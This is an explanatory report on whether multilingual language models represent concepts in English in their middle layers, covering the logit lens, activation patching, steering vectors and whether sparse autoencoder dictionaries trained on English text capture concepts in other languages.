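# Does a multilingual model think in English, and would a dictionary trained on English text capture concepts from other languages?

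## What would it mean for a model to think in English, and what is a sparse dictionary?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages, although most of its training text is usually in one. Much of the early work in this area used Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). English made up 89.70 per cent of those tokens and Chinese 0.13 per cent, yet the models can translate into Chinese and fill gaps in Chinese sentences. A common guess is that such a model turns its input into English, works in English and translates the result back at the end. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea, and quotes a news report that described a chatbot as thinking in English and switching to Estonian at the last moment.

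Researchers often use a sparse dictionary to find out which concepts are active inside a model. The dictionary is a large set of learned directions, and researchers decompose the model's internal activity into those directions. Many of these dictionaries are trained almost entirely on English text. Whether they also work for Chinese or Estonian depends partly on how the model represents meaning across languages.

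"Thinking in English" can also refer to the chain of reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Developers train them to write it mostly in English, or for some models in Chinese, according to *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Developers can also train a model to reason in the language of the prompt. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 added a reward for this because the model otherwise drifted into mixing languages. *HealMed* (2026), a medical evaluation, addresses the question of what language a multilingual model thinks in by counting written chains. Of nine that one medical model produced for Japanese questions, seven were mainly in Japanese and two in English. Such counts don't show whether the model's internal vectors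 are centred on English, which is the question here. A model could write fluent Japanese reasoning from vectors centred on English, and it could write English from vectors that belong to no language.

### From a French word to a Chinese one

One prompt that Wendler and colleagues used lists four French words with their Chinese translations ("neige" with 雪, "montagne" with 山, and so on), then gives "fleur", French for "flower", and stops where the Chinese word should come. The correct next token is 花.

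The model first cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in Llama 2 has 32,000 entries. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest. A stack of layers (32 in the smallest model, 80 in the largest) then revises these vectors one layer at a time. Each layer looks at the vector for the current token and those for all earlier tokens, computes a correction, and adds it:

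hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ(current and earlier vectors after layer j−1)

Here hⱼ is the vector for one token after layer j, and fⱼ is what layer j computes. Because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the end of the prompt to predict the next token. It multiplies the vector by an output matrix U, or unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which is high when the vector points the same way as that token's row. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the model predicts correctly, 花 gets the highest probability.

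Nothing comparable happens in the middle layers, where a vector is just a few thousand numbers with no word attached. But it has the same length as a final vector, so one can apply U to it anyway. This is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020:

probabilities after layer j = softmax(U·hⱼ)

In practice, a normalisation step comes before the multiplication. For the "fleur" prompt, we apply U to the last token's vector after each layer and take the highest-scoring word. In the middle layers of Llama 2 that word is "flower", an observation that started much of the debate.

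The lens can miss information in a vector. Any part of the vector at right angles to a token's row in U adds nothing to that token's score. The rows of U span the whole space in Llama 2, so every direction affects at least one score, but Wendler and colleagues found that much of a middle-layer vector points in directions that hardly change any score. Later layers may still use the information stored there. The lens can also represent a concept only as a token, and it shows only what a vector resembles, which may differ from how the rest of the model uses it.

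Activation patching gets at that last point by interfering with the computation. One runs the model on a source prompt S and on a target prompt T, and during the target run overwrites one vector with its counterpart from the source run:

hⱼ(T) ← hⱼ(S)

The rest of the target run then proceeds as usual. Suppose T is the "fleur" prompt and S asks for the Italian translation of the German "Buch" (book). If the patched model still answers 花, the copied vector contained nothing that affected the answer at that layer. If it answers "fiore", Italian for flower, the patch transferred the output language but not the concept. If it answers 书, Chinese for book, the patch transferred only the concept, and "libro" would mean that it transferred both. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) based their experiments in *Separating Tongue from Thought* on this scheme because the logit lens is only observational.

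A patch might succeed because the copied vector supplied the meaning of a particular sentence, or only because it carried a general signal such as "answer in English". To distinguish these cases, Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, repeat each patch with a vector from an unrelated sentence and with the average of vectors from many sentences. If these vectors work just as well, the patch's success cannot have depended on the content of the original sentence.

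Patches that copy only one direction of a vector, and leave the rest alone, can also mislead by reproducing an output without copying its cause. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives a toy example with vectors of three numbers. One run produces (2, 0, 1) and another (0, 0, 0). The rest of the model adds the second and third numbers, so it outputs 1 for the first run and 0 for the second. Copying only the part of the first vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the zero vector to (1, 1, 0) and the output to 1. The patch appears to have found the cause, but the original output came from the third number, which the patch never changed. The patched output comes from the second number, which was 0 in both runs and changed only because the runs differed in the first number, which the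 model ignores. Each feature in a sparse dictionary is also a single direction, so experiments that edit features carry the same risk.

### Three hypotheses about the middle layers

Interpretability researchers commonly suppose that the early layers assemble tokens into larger units, the middle layers work on meanings, and the last layers choose words. The middle stage is the concept space. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, distinguish three hypotheses about it:

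1. Models operate in a space that is English-centric, or centred on whatever language dominated their training.
2. Models operate in a language-agnostic space.
3. Models operate in a language-specific space, which the language of the input determines.

Under the third hypothesis, the vector for "fleur" belongs to a French space and need not resemble the vector for the English "flower". To translate "fleur" into Chinese, the model would need a mapping specific to French and Chinese.

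The second hypothesis, the language-neutral picture, says that the two words share one representation of the concept. Schut and colleagues explain it with the English "cat" and the Dutch "kat", which would have the same representation. That cannot be literally true of the whole vector, since the model must keep track of the language somewhere. Dumas and colleagues write down one form the idea could take, in which the vector is a sum:

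vector for "fleur" = part for the concept FLOWER + part for French

with the two parts in separate subspaces at right angles to each other. One could then change the language without disturbing the concept, or the other way round.

People often confuse two versions of the English-centred picture. In the strong version, the model passes through the English word, so the middle-layer vector is the one for "flower" and no longer encodes French. In the weak version, the vector represents a shared concept but lies closer to the output row for "flower" than to the row for 花, because the model saw much more English. Wendler and colleagues favour the weak version and speak of "concepts biased toward English". Their view is close enough to the neutral picture that Schut and colleagues, who argue for the first hypothesis, count the Wendler paper as evidence for the second.

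Part of the dispute is about how much bias a shared space can have before it stops being neutral. Schut and colleagues propose a test that uses steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream to push the output towards a topic or a language. One for "love" might be the vector for "love" minus the vector for "hate". If the concept space is neutral, a topic vector computed from Dutch sentences should steer Dutch output about as well as one computed from English sentences, but if English is at the centre, the English one should do better. Schut and colleagues also think the answer depends on the kind of word, with nouns and verbs more English-centred than words like "the" and "and".

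### What a sparse dictionary does

The individual numbers in a residual-stream vector seldom mean anything by themselves. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and so store them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder, the most common kind of sparse dictionary, tries to recover those directions. It is a small separate network that takes in a vector h and rebuilds it from a few entries in a long list. In the form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe, with the symbols simplified, it consists of two equations:

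a = σ(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·a + c

The first is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E computes a raw score for one dictionary entry, with b as an adjustable offset. The function σ determines which entries fire. In the JumpReLU design of *Jumping Ahead*, each entry has its own threshold θ. Raw scores above θ pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. Raw scores are often slightly positive even when the concept is absent, so without the threshold the entry would fire faintly on irrelevant text. Other designs keep only the k largest scores.

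The second equation is the decoder. Each column of D is a direction in the residual stream. The rebuilt vector ĥ is the sum of the columns that fired, each multiplied by its strength in a, plus a constant c. A feature is one such direction together with the rule for when it fires.

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make one loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(number of features that fired)

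The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Using more features makes the vector easier to rebuild but increases the penalty, so adding one more active feature lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than λ. Qian and Scherrer, for example, use a dictionary of about 262,000 features to analyse a version of Google's Gemma 3 whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions. Only about 100 to 150 of those features are active on a given vector.

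The people who train the dictionary choose the text over which the loss is averaged. They run this text through the trained model, collect the resulting vectors, and fit the dictionary to them. The dictionary's training text is therefore separate from the model's. A model may have been trained on billions of Chinese tokens while its dictionary was fitted only to vectors from other languages. In this report, an "English-trained dictionary" is one fitted to text that is all or nearly all English, whatever languages the model was trained on. Schut and colleagues chose not to use ready-made dictionaries in their study because those available were "predominantly trained on English data".

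The text used to train a dictionary affects how well it fits the model, even within one language. The interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two dictionaries for the same small chat model, similar in size and settings, one trained on chat conversations and the other on a general corpus of mostly web text. On chat data, the chat dictionary accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in the model's vectors and the web dictionary for 75 per cent. On the web corpus, the web dictionary accounted for 81 per cent and the chat dictionary for 74 per cent. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues for a similar effect across languages, in which features that are frequent in English dominate an English-only dictionary, and rarer features specific to other languages are weak or missing. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat gaps in the training text as a separate source of failure, and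 list script, tokenisation and the frequency of grammatical constructions among the things that can be unbalanced.

### Three things "capture" can mean

A dictionary has reconstruction coverage of a concept if it rebuilds the relevant vectors with little error. Qian and Scherrer measure this by dividing the length of the error by the length of the original vector and subtracting the result from one. On the prompts they studied, the score was 0.90 to 0.96 for the Gemma dictionaries and only 0.26 to 0.55 for a set made for Llama 3.1. An analysis that works through features can't detect whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. Even at a score of 0.95, the error is a twentieth as long as the vector, so a weakly represented concept could be missing entirely.

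Feature coverage is more demanding. It requires one feature, or a small identifiable set, to fire when the concept is present and not otherwise. A dictionary can rebuild the vector for a Chinese sentence quite well from dozens of loosely related features, none of which tracks the sentence's meaning. Even a feature that seems to match a concept may often fail to fire when that concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that these failures can't be found by looking only at passages where the feature fires. They had a language model write new passages similar to the ones that activated each feature, and counted how often the feature fired again. Of 1,347 features that had scored well on interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages. The share of passages on which a feature fails to fire is its miss rate. Some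 misses occur because the sparsity penalty can train a general "maths" feature not to fire whenever a narrower "algebra" feature does, so a miss does not prove that the information is absent.

A feature's label, the short description that people read, has label coverage if it holds in every language, including those missing from the passages used to write it. In the standard procedure, a language model writes the description from passages on which the feature fires, and a second model uses it to predict where the feature will fire on new text. Lamsiyah and colleagues call such a description a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. Suppose a feature fires only on harmful requests in English. The label "harmful requests" would pass a test on English text, but it would be wrong because the feature doesn't fire on harmful requests in other languages. A label can also be too narrow, naming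 only an English word when the feature fires on that word's meaning in twenty languages.

These distinctions matter to anyone who audits a model through its features, as developers have begun to do. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic listed sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools it had tried for investigating the model's behaviour. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful requests" stays at zero while a user writes in Thai. An auditor can't tell from the zero alone whether the user asked for nothing harmful, or whether the model understood a harmful request but the dictionary has no feature that fires on it in Thai.

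## Why do the middle layers of multilingual models read out as English?

Wendler and colleagues designed prompts like the "fleur" one to have one obvious continuation that belongs to only one language, so that the logit lens results would be clear. Many tokens are shared between languages ("an" is common in English, French and German), so they searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations. They worked with 139 of these, mostly nouns, and used three kinds of prompt. Translation prompts follow the pattern of the "fleur" prompt. Repetition prompts ask for a copy of a Chinese word. Cloze prompts are Chinese sentences that describe something, such as a thing that is often a gift and grows in gardens, and leave a gap for its name.

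The probabilities of the correct Chinese token and its English counterpart, measured after every layer, followed the same sequence in all three sizes of Llama 2, for both translation and cloze prompts. Neither token had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English token's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese token's overtook it near the end. Prompts in German, French and Russian gave the same pattern, as did Mistral-7B, a model from outside the Llama family.

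### From noise to English to Chinese

For translation into Chinese in the 80-layer model, Wendler and colleagues also tracked two other quantities, entropy and token energy, and divided the layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | More probable language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

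Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads probability across tokens. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, it would be about 15 bits, so we learn almost nothing from the lens at 14 bits. At 1–2 bits, the probability is as concentrated as if it were split evenly among two to four tokens.

Token energy measures how much of a vector points towards output tokens at all:

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, uₜ) over all tokens t) ÷ (average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over all pairs of tokens s and t)

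Here uₜ is the row of the output matrix U for token t, and cos² is the squared cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The denominator scales the energy so that a vector as close to the token rows as they are to one another has an energy of 1, or 100 per cent. At an energy of 20 per cent, the average in the numerator is only 4 per cent of the average in the denominator, and at 30 per cent it is 9 per cent.

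The energy stays low through the whole English phase and jumps only when Chinese takes over. This is the main reason Wendler and colleagues reject the idea that the model translates into English and then starts again from the English word. If it did, one would expect the middle-layer vectors to look like output vectors for English words, with higher energy. They conclude that the middle-layer vector holds a concept biased towards English, together with information about the context and the target language.

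An invented example shows how little bias is needed for middle layers to read out as English. Suppose that only two directions matter, one for the concept FLOWER and one for language, with English at the positive end. Let the output row for "flower" be (0.8, 0.6) and the row for 花 be (0.5, −0.87). Both have a length of about one, but the English row has a larger concept component. A middle-layer vector of (10, 0) encodes the concept strongly and no language at all. It gives "flower" a score of 8 and 花 a score of 5, so after softmax "flower" is e³, or about 20, times as probable. If the last layers then move the vector to (10, −5), the scores become 5 and 9.35, and 花 becomes more probable. The lens would show a confident English phase even though the vector never had an English component.

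But low token energy shows only that the vector holds a lot besides a word. A vector made up of the English word "flower" plus a lot of context would also have low energy, so the measurements rule out only the most extreme version of the strong English-centred picture, in which the middle layers contain the English word and little else.

English doesn't always come first on the repetition prompts. When Llama 2 has to copy a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese token rises alongside that of the English one or even before it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that this is because all their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. Perhaps the model has less need to go through English when a language has its own tokens. But the Estonian results in their appendix don't fit this explanation. Only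 one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet Estonian also overtakes English in the intermediate layers when the smallest Llama 2 copies a word.

### Ordinary sentences

Single words in a rigid template are very different from normal text. Schut and colleagues had four other models write 720 sentences each, continuing open-ended prompts, and applied the lens at every word. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat with "l'eau au calme du lac" ("the calm water of the lake"), the lens showed English words for "eau" and "lac" but not for "du". In a Dutch sentence, the lens showed "growing" several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("to grow").

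To count such cases, Schut and colleagues gave GPT-4o each generated word along with the English words the lens decoded, and asked it to grade the best match from 1 to 5. They counted a grade of 4 (close synonym) or 5 (exact translation) as routing through English, and checked 100 of the grades by hand. The table gives their results for Mandarin and how each model splits up the Mandarin versions of their test words.

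| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words routed through English | Mandarin test words that are one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% | 50 of 64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 0 of 64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% | 35 of 64 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% | 47 of 64 |

Routing through English falls as the number of training languages rises, and only Aya's training languages include Mandarin. Tokenisation explains much less, since Gemma has the most routing even though it also has the most single-token words. Four models are too few to be sure. Schut and colleagues note that the training languages don't explain why Mixtral and Llama differ on French and German, which are major languages for both. They suggest that model size matters too.

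A word counts as routed if its English equivalent appears in the decoded layers, even if it only narrowly beat the alternatives, so the invented FLOWER vector would count in full. These shares therefore don't measure how English the vectors are, and both the weak and strong versions of the English-centred picture would predict a share of 71 per cent.

Nouns and verbs often went through English, while function words such as prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did in Aya and Llama. Schut and colleagues infer that models choose the meaningful words in an English-centred space and handle grammar in the language of the text. The method may explain part of the difference, because GPT-4o had to find English equivalents and "du" has no single one. English function words also appear under other conditions. Qian and Scherrer applied the lens to the last token of prompts for translation from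 English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian. The total probability of English-only function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Their patching experiments show a similar English default. Their result and Schut's can both be true, because Qian and Scherrer used English source text and counted any English function word, whether or not it translated the next word.

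### Why do English steering vectors work better?

Lens readings are only observations, so Schut and colleagues also intervened on the model. Their dataset has 72 target words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", each with ten sentences and ten prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. The prompts are open-ended, so "She took a" can continue with "bus" or "walk". For each word and language, they computed a topic vector by taking the vectors for sentences about the topic and subtracting those for a contrasting set of sentences. They added this to the residual stream along with a second vector that pushed the output towards the desired language. They counted steering as successful if the model wrote a sentence containing the target word without collapsing into stuttering.

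English topic vectors generally worked best, even when the output was in another language and they were compared with vectors from that language. This is surprising if each language has its own concept space, because Dutch vectors should then work best for Dutch output. Schut and colleagues argue that the result also counts against a neutral space, in which vectors from all languages should work equally well.

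That last step assumes that all the vectors are equally good estimates. They might not be. Suppose there is a perfectly neutral direction c for a topic, and the vector computed from sentences in language L is

v_L = c + n_L

where n_L is everything else that got into the estimate: quirks of the ten sentences, effects of splitting words into tokens, leftover traces of the language. If these errors are at right angles to c and to one another, then

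cos(v_English, v_Dutch) = cos(v_English, c) × cos(v_Dutch, c)

Schut and colleagues report that topic vectors from different languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. That similarity could arise if the English vector had a cosine of 0.95 with the shared concept direction c and the Dutch vector had a cosine of 0.84. The English vector would then steer Dutch text better than the Dutch vector does, even though c is not specific to English.

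We might expect cleaner vectors from English because the models were trained on far more of it and split its words into fewer tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B, the test words average 1.39 tokens in English and 2.09 in Dutch. English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer, which could be because they are better estimates or because the model's space is centred on English. Using more sentences per vector would help to separate these explanations, because averaging reduces random error but not a true English bias. It would not remove errors caused by tokenisation, but averaging over several languages should cancel many of them. Dumas and colleagues have tried averaging over languages in patching experiments.

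A smaller test found no clear English advantage. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) steered the sentiment of Llama 3's continuations of 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts, using the difference between "Good" and "Bad" or between the equivalent words in the text's language. The English pair worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese one, and results for Llama 2 were similar. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared space, while Schut and colleagues cite it in support of an English-centred one. The neutral picture predicts this result, but the test used only one pair of very common words per language, so it provides little evidence about rarer concepts, where the quality of the estimate might matter more.

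Schut and colleagues' own experiment with facts also points towards a shared representation. They took the vector for "The capital of Canada is" and that for its Dutch translation, and mixed the two in varying proportions:

α·h(Dutch prompt) + (1 − α)·h(English prompt)

If each vector is a shared part for Ottawa plus a part for the language, mixing the vectors from two languages keeps the shared part intact and changes only the language part. As predicted, accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. The models tended to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues count as further evidence of an English-centred space. But this tendency could also arise in the layers that choose words, after the model has retrieved the fact.

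### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If English appears in the middle layers because it dominates the training text, other training mixtures should produce other languages there, and they do. Wu and colleagues found the reverse of Llama's pattern in Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese. When Baichuan-2 reads English, its middle layers are closer to Chinese tokens. BLOOM, whose training mixture is relatively balanced, has no clear language in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens are mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

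BLOOM is the most informative of these cases because Wu and colleagues also tested for shared meaning without the lens. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese translations, the two sentences' vectors were more similar than those of unrelated pairs, most of all in the middle layers. This was true of BLOOM as well. A model can therefore represent the same meaning similarly in two languages without that representation resembling words in either, so reading out as English isn't what makes Llama's middle layers shared across languages.

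English words also appear where no other human language is involved. Wu and colleagues looked at 6,923 commas in Python lists and found that after a comma, the middle layers of Llama 2 are closer to "and" than to the item that comes next. English words may be the nearest labels in the vocabulary for much of what the model represents, which fits this pattern better than the idea that the model translates Python into English.

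*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size that differ in how much Japanese they were trained on: Llama 2; Swallow, which is Llama 2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90 per cent of them Japanese; and LLM-jp, trained from scratch on English and Japanese in equal parts. On prompts with Japanese answers, Llama 2's middle layers read out as English, and Swallow's as a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp's showed almost no English on the repetition and cloze tasks. When the answer was in a language LLM-jp had hardly seen, its middle layers showed more of whichever main language was closer to it: Japanese for Chinese answers, English for French ones. Swallow fitted this pattern less well. When it translated between Chinese and French, its middle layers showed more Japanese for French answers than for Chinese ones.

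In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the bias affects the answer and not just the word for it. They asked in Japanese for the month in which the Japanese school year begins, which is April, the fourth month. Llama 2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start, and only the late layers produced the right answer. In Swallow the Japanese character for nine came up once, and in LLM-jp it never did. This is a single prompt, but if the pattern is general, a model trained mostly on English may start from an English-speaking country's version of a fact as well as from an English word. Since Llama 2's late layers did produce the right answer, it must have been recoverable from somewhere in the model's activity.

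Zhong and colleagues also examined what changes between Swallow's middle layers and its output. For 30 pairs of English and Japanese words, they subtracted the vector after layer 26 from the vector after layer 40 and averaged the differences. Adding this average to a layer-26 vector usually changed the top word from English to its Japanese equivalent. The large changes were in a few dimensions. This roughly fits the language-neutral picture, in which the concept stays the same while later layers adjust a separate language component.

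A model trained on many major languages has a more mixed read-out. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compares Aya-23-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese on 54 translation tasks. In a translation from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1 read out mostly as English until the final layers, and the Chinese-adapted model mostly as Chinese. Aya read out as several languages in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the strongest, but it was also the input language, so this is weak evidence that Aya uses English as a pivot between languages. Across all the tasks and models, the output language affected the readings more than the input language did.

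Reasoning models differ in a similar way. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, applies the lens to Qwen-3, Swallow, and CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese. Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it.

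For languages in other scripts, there can be another stage. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 2 translates "door" into Hindi, pieces of the word's spelling in Latin letters, "darwaza", appear before the Hindi script does. The researchers then searched the last ten layers of a version of Gemma 2 for such romanized forms, counting those with a probability above 0.1. They found them in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. At the first token of a word, the forms appear in no more than 1 per cent of cases for most languages, but at the last token they appear in up to 20 per cent. Saji and colleagues see them as a bridge between concepts and native script. Since the forms hardly appear at the first token, where the model selects the word, they probably have more to do with spelling than with meaning. The romanized forms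 also show that Latin letters in a lens reading aren't always English.

### What the lens misses

The lens doesn't show much of what a vector contains, because the rows of U vary much more along some directions than others. In the largest Llama 2, a quarter of the principal directions account for half of the variation among the rows, and 54 per cent account for 80 per cent. If a model stored what is specific to a Chinese concept in the remaining directions, the lens would show only the English word.

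The lens is especially unreliable in early layers because training never requires their vectors to be readable through U. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a script, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers for this reason. The concept may therefore still be present in the first half of Llama 2, even though the lens doesn't show it there.

Tokenisation makes some languages harder to detect with the lens than others. The lens predicts one token at a time, so it can show an English word whole if the word is a single token. In Mixtral, none of Schut's Mandarin test words is a single token, so the lens can show them only in pieces. Some tokenisers even split a single character into bytes that mean nothing alone, which Saji and colleagues name as a limitation of their own work. Zhong and colleagues partly solve the problem by feeding the model a word's tokens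 one after another and multiplying the probabilities that the lens gives at the same layer. This makes longer words comparable in principle, but each extra token lowers the product because its probability is below one.

Words that look alike in two languages cause a different kind of error. "Water" is spelled the same in Dutch and English, so when it appears in the lens output, it could be either language. Schut and colleagues mark the share of their routing results that such words could explain. Wendler and colleagues discarded words whose translation begins with the same token, such as "photograph" and "photographier". Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so Zhong and colleagues chose pairs that differ, such as 原則 and 原则 ("principle"). Trinley and colleagues concede that some overlap probably remains in their data, which weakens the finding that Aya passes through Japanese on the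 way to Chinese. *LinguaMap* (2026) reassembles whole words before identifying their language, which resolves ambiguous fragments but doesn't help with whole words that two languages share, such as "water".

The tuned lens is meant to improve on the untrained lens by learning a correction for each layer, so that the vector better predicts the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because a lens trained to predict a Chinese answer would learn to turn any English in the intermediate layers into Chinese.

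Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared both lenses with a method that doesn't use output tokens. For each layer, they fitted a cluster to the vectors from each language's text, then checked which cluster a new vector most resembled. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary lens gave much more weight to English, while the tuned lens and the clusters favoured the language of the question. The gap was especially large for Llama 3.1. For Apertus, a more multilingual model, all the methods gave English little weight on average in the late layers.

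Each method has a built-in bias. The ordinary lens depends on output rows that may favour English, the tuned lens learns to anticipate the output language, and the clusters come from text sorted by input language. Bayazit and colleagues found that the lens and the clusters seldom agreed on the dominant language at any point in the training of the models Apertus and OLMo-2. They had no independent measure of a model's internal language to check either method against, and they didn't test whether changing the vectors would change the output.

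## What happens when activations are swapped between languages?

To find out what middle-layer vectors do, Dumas and colleagues used activation patching on translation prompts in the smallest Llama 2 model, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. The source prompts are for translating a German word, such as the word for BOOK, into Italian. The target prompts are for translating a French word, such as the word for LEMON, into Chinese. Each prompt starts with five example translations between the same two languages. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. They did this for 200 pairs of prompts built from 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts.

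| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬, Chinese for "lemon" | nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone", Italian for "lemon" | the output language |
| 16–31 | "libro", Italian for "book" | the output language and the concept |

The middle row is informative because neither prompt asks for "limone". The copied vector must therefore have contained the instruction to answer in Italian before it contained BOOK. The ranges meet at layer 16 because one answer replaces the other there.

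In the early layers, the last token's vector seems to hold no information about the translation. Dumas and colleagues also copied in vectors from prompts that paired random words in random languages and so contained no task. Up to layer 11, these patches did not harm the translation. The last token of each prompt is an opening quotation mark, and its vector at that stage probably encodes only that an answer should follow.

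The fourth combination, BOOK in Chinese (书), never became the likely answer, because by the time the vector of the prompt's last token encodes the concept, it also encodes the output language. To produce 书, Dumas and colleagues instead patched the last token of the word to be translated, replacing its vector at one layer and every layer after it. The model then copied BOOK from that position to the last token of the target prompt, whose vector still encoded the instruction to answer in Chinese. Patches that started at any layer from 0 to 15 made 书 very probable. Later patches failed because the model had already copied LEMON to the prompt's last token.

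### Averaging a concept over five languages

So one can change the language without the concept, and the concept without the language. Dumas and colleagues point out that two hypotheses are still possible:

1. The concept is independent of the language. The model works out the output language, identifies BOOK, and then finds the Chinese word for it. It needs one route from concepts to words for each output language.
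2. The concept is entangled with the language. The copied vector stands for BOOK-in-German, and the model has a separate route from German to Chinese, another from French to Chinese, and so on.

To decide between them, they averaged the vectors for BOOK from five source prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If the first hypothesis is right, each vector is a sum of a concept part z_BOOK and a language part z_L, and the average is

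(1/5)·Σ(z_BOOK + z_L) = z_BOOK + (1/5)·Σ z_L

If the model represents concepts separately from language, averaging vectors from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts keeps the concept intact and blurs only the language. If each concept is instead tied to its language, the average mixes five different representations, and the model has no way to translate from that mixture. The probability of 书 ("book") should then fall, but it rose above its level with a vector from a single prompt.

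Dumas and colleagues found no gain when they averaged over five different sets of examples for the same German–Italian pair. The gain from averaging across languages therefore probably wasn't just noise reduction, which any averaging can provide. They suggest that the average across languages works like a majority vote, in which languages where the model identified the concept correctly outweigh those where it didn't.

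Averaging across languages also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The "limone" stage was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that language and concept arrive closer together in those models. Another experiment, which also included Gemma 2 2B, had the patched model define the concept instead of translating it. Llama 2's definitions matched dictionary definitions about as well as, or better than, those it wrote when given the word itself, so the averaged vector must contain more than a pointer to a translation.

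### What the average can't rule out

The equation above leaves out a possible third part. Suppose that the vector for BOOK in language L is

z_BOOK + z_L + r_L

where r_L is whatever is specific to the concept in that language, such as the other senses of the German word. For a simple case, let z_BOOK and each r_L have length 1, and let them all be at right angles to one another. Leaving the language parts aside, half of the squared length of a single vector is then specific to one language. In an average over five languages, the remainders shrink to a combined squared length of 1/5, so the shared part makes up five sixths of the total. The averaged vector would translate better than any single one, even though each single vector was half language-specific. The experiment shows that a shared part exists and that it is enough for choosing a word, but says little about the size of the remainder.

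The result counts against separate spaces for each language, the third hypothesis Schut and colleagues distinguish, but both the English-centred and language-neutral hypotheses predict it. If Llama 2 turned each foreign word for "book" into the vector for the English word, the five vectors would be almost identical and their average would still translate well.

There are two narrower problems. First, Chinese is both the language of the answer and one of the five input languages in the main experiment, so a fifth of the average comes from a prompt that contains the Chinese word for the source concept. Second, the concepts come from a list of 200 words for things that are easy to draw, like "book" and "lemon". We'd most expect languages to agree on words like these, and Dumas and colleagues note that more complex or language-specific concepts might behave differently.

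### When the shared part appears in training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) at least partly address both problems in *When Meanings Meet*. They drew 398 nouns, including abstract and rare ones, from a word list with human translations. They averaged over up to 42 language pairs, leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt. They also checked the whole word the model wrote, whereas Dumas and colleagues had measured the probability of its first token. Their main model, EuroLLM-1.7B, has 26 saved checkpoints from a training run of four trillion tokens, so they could track how the shared space developed.

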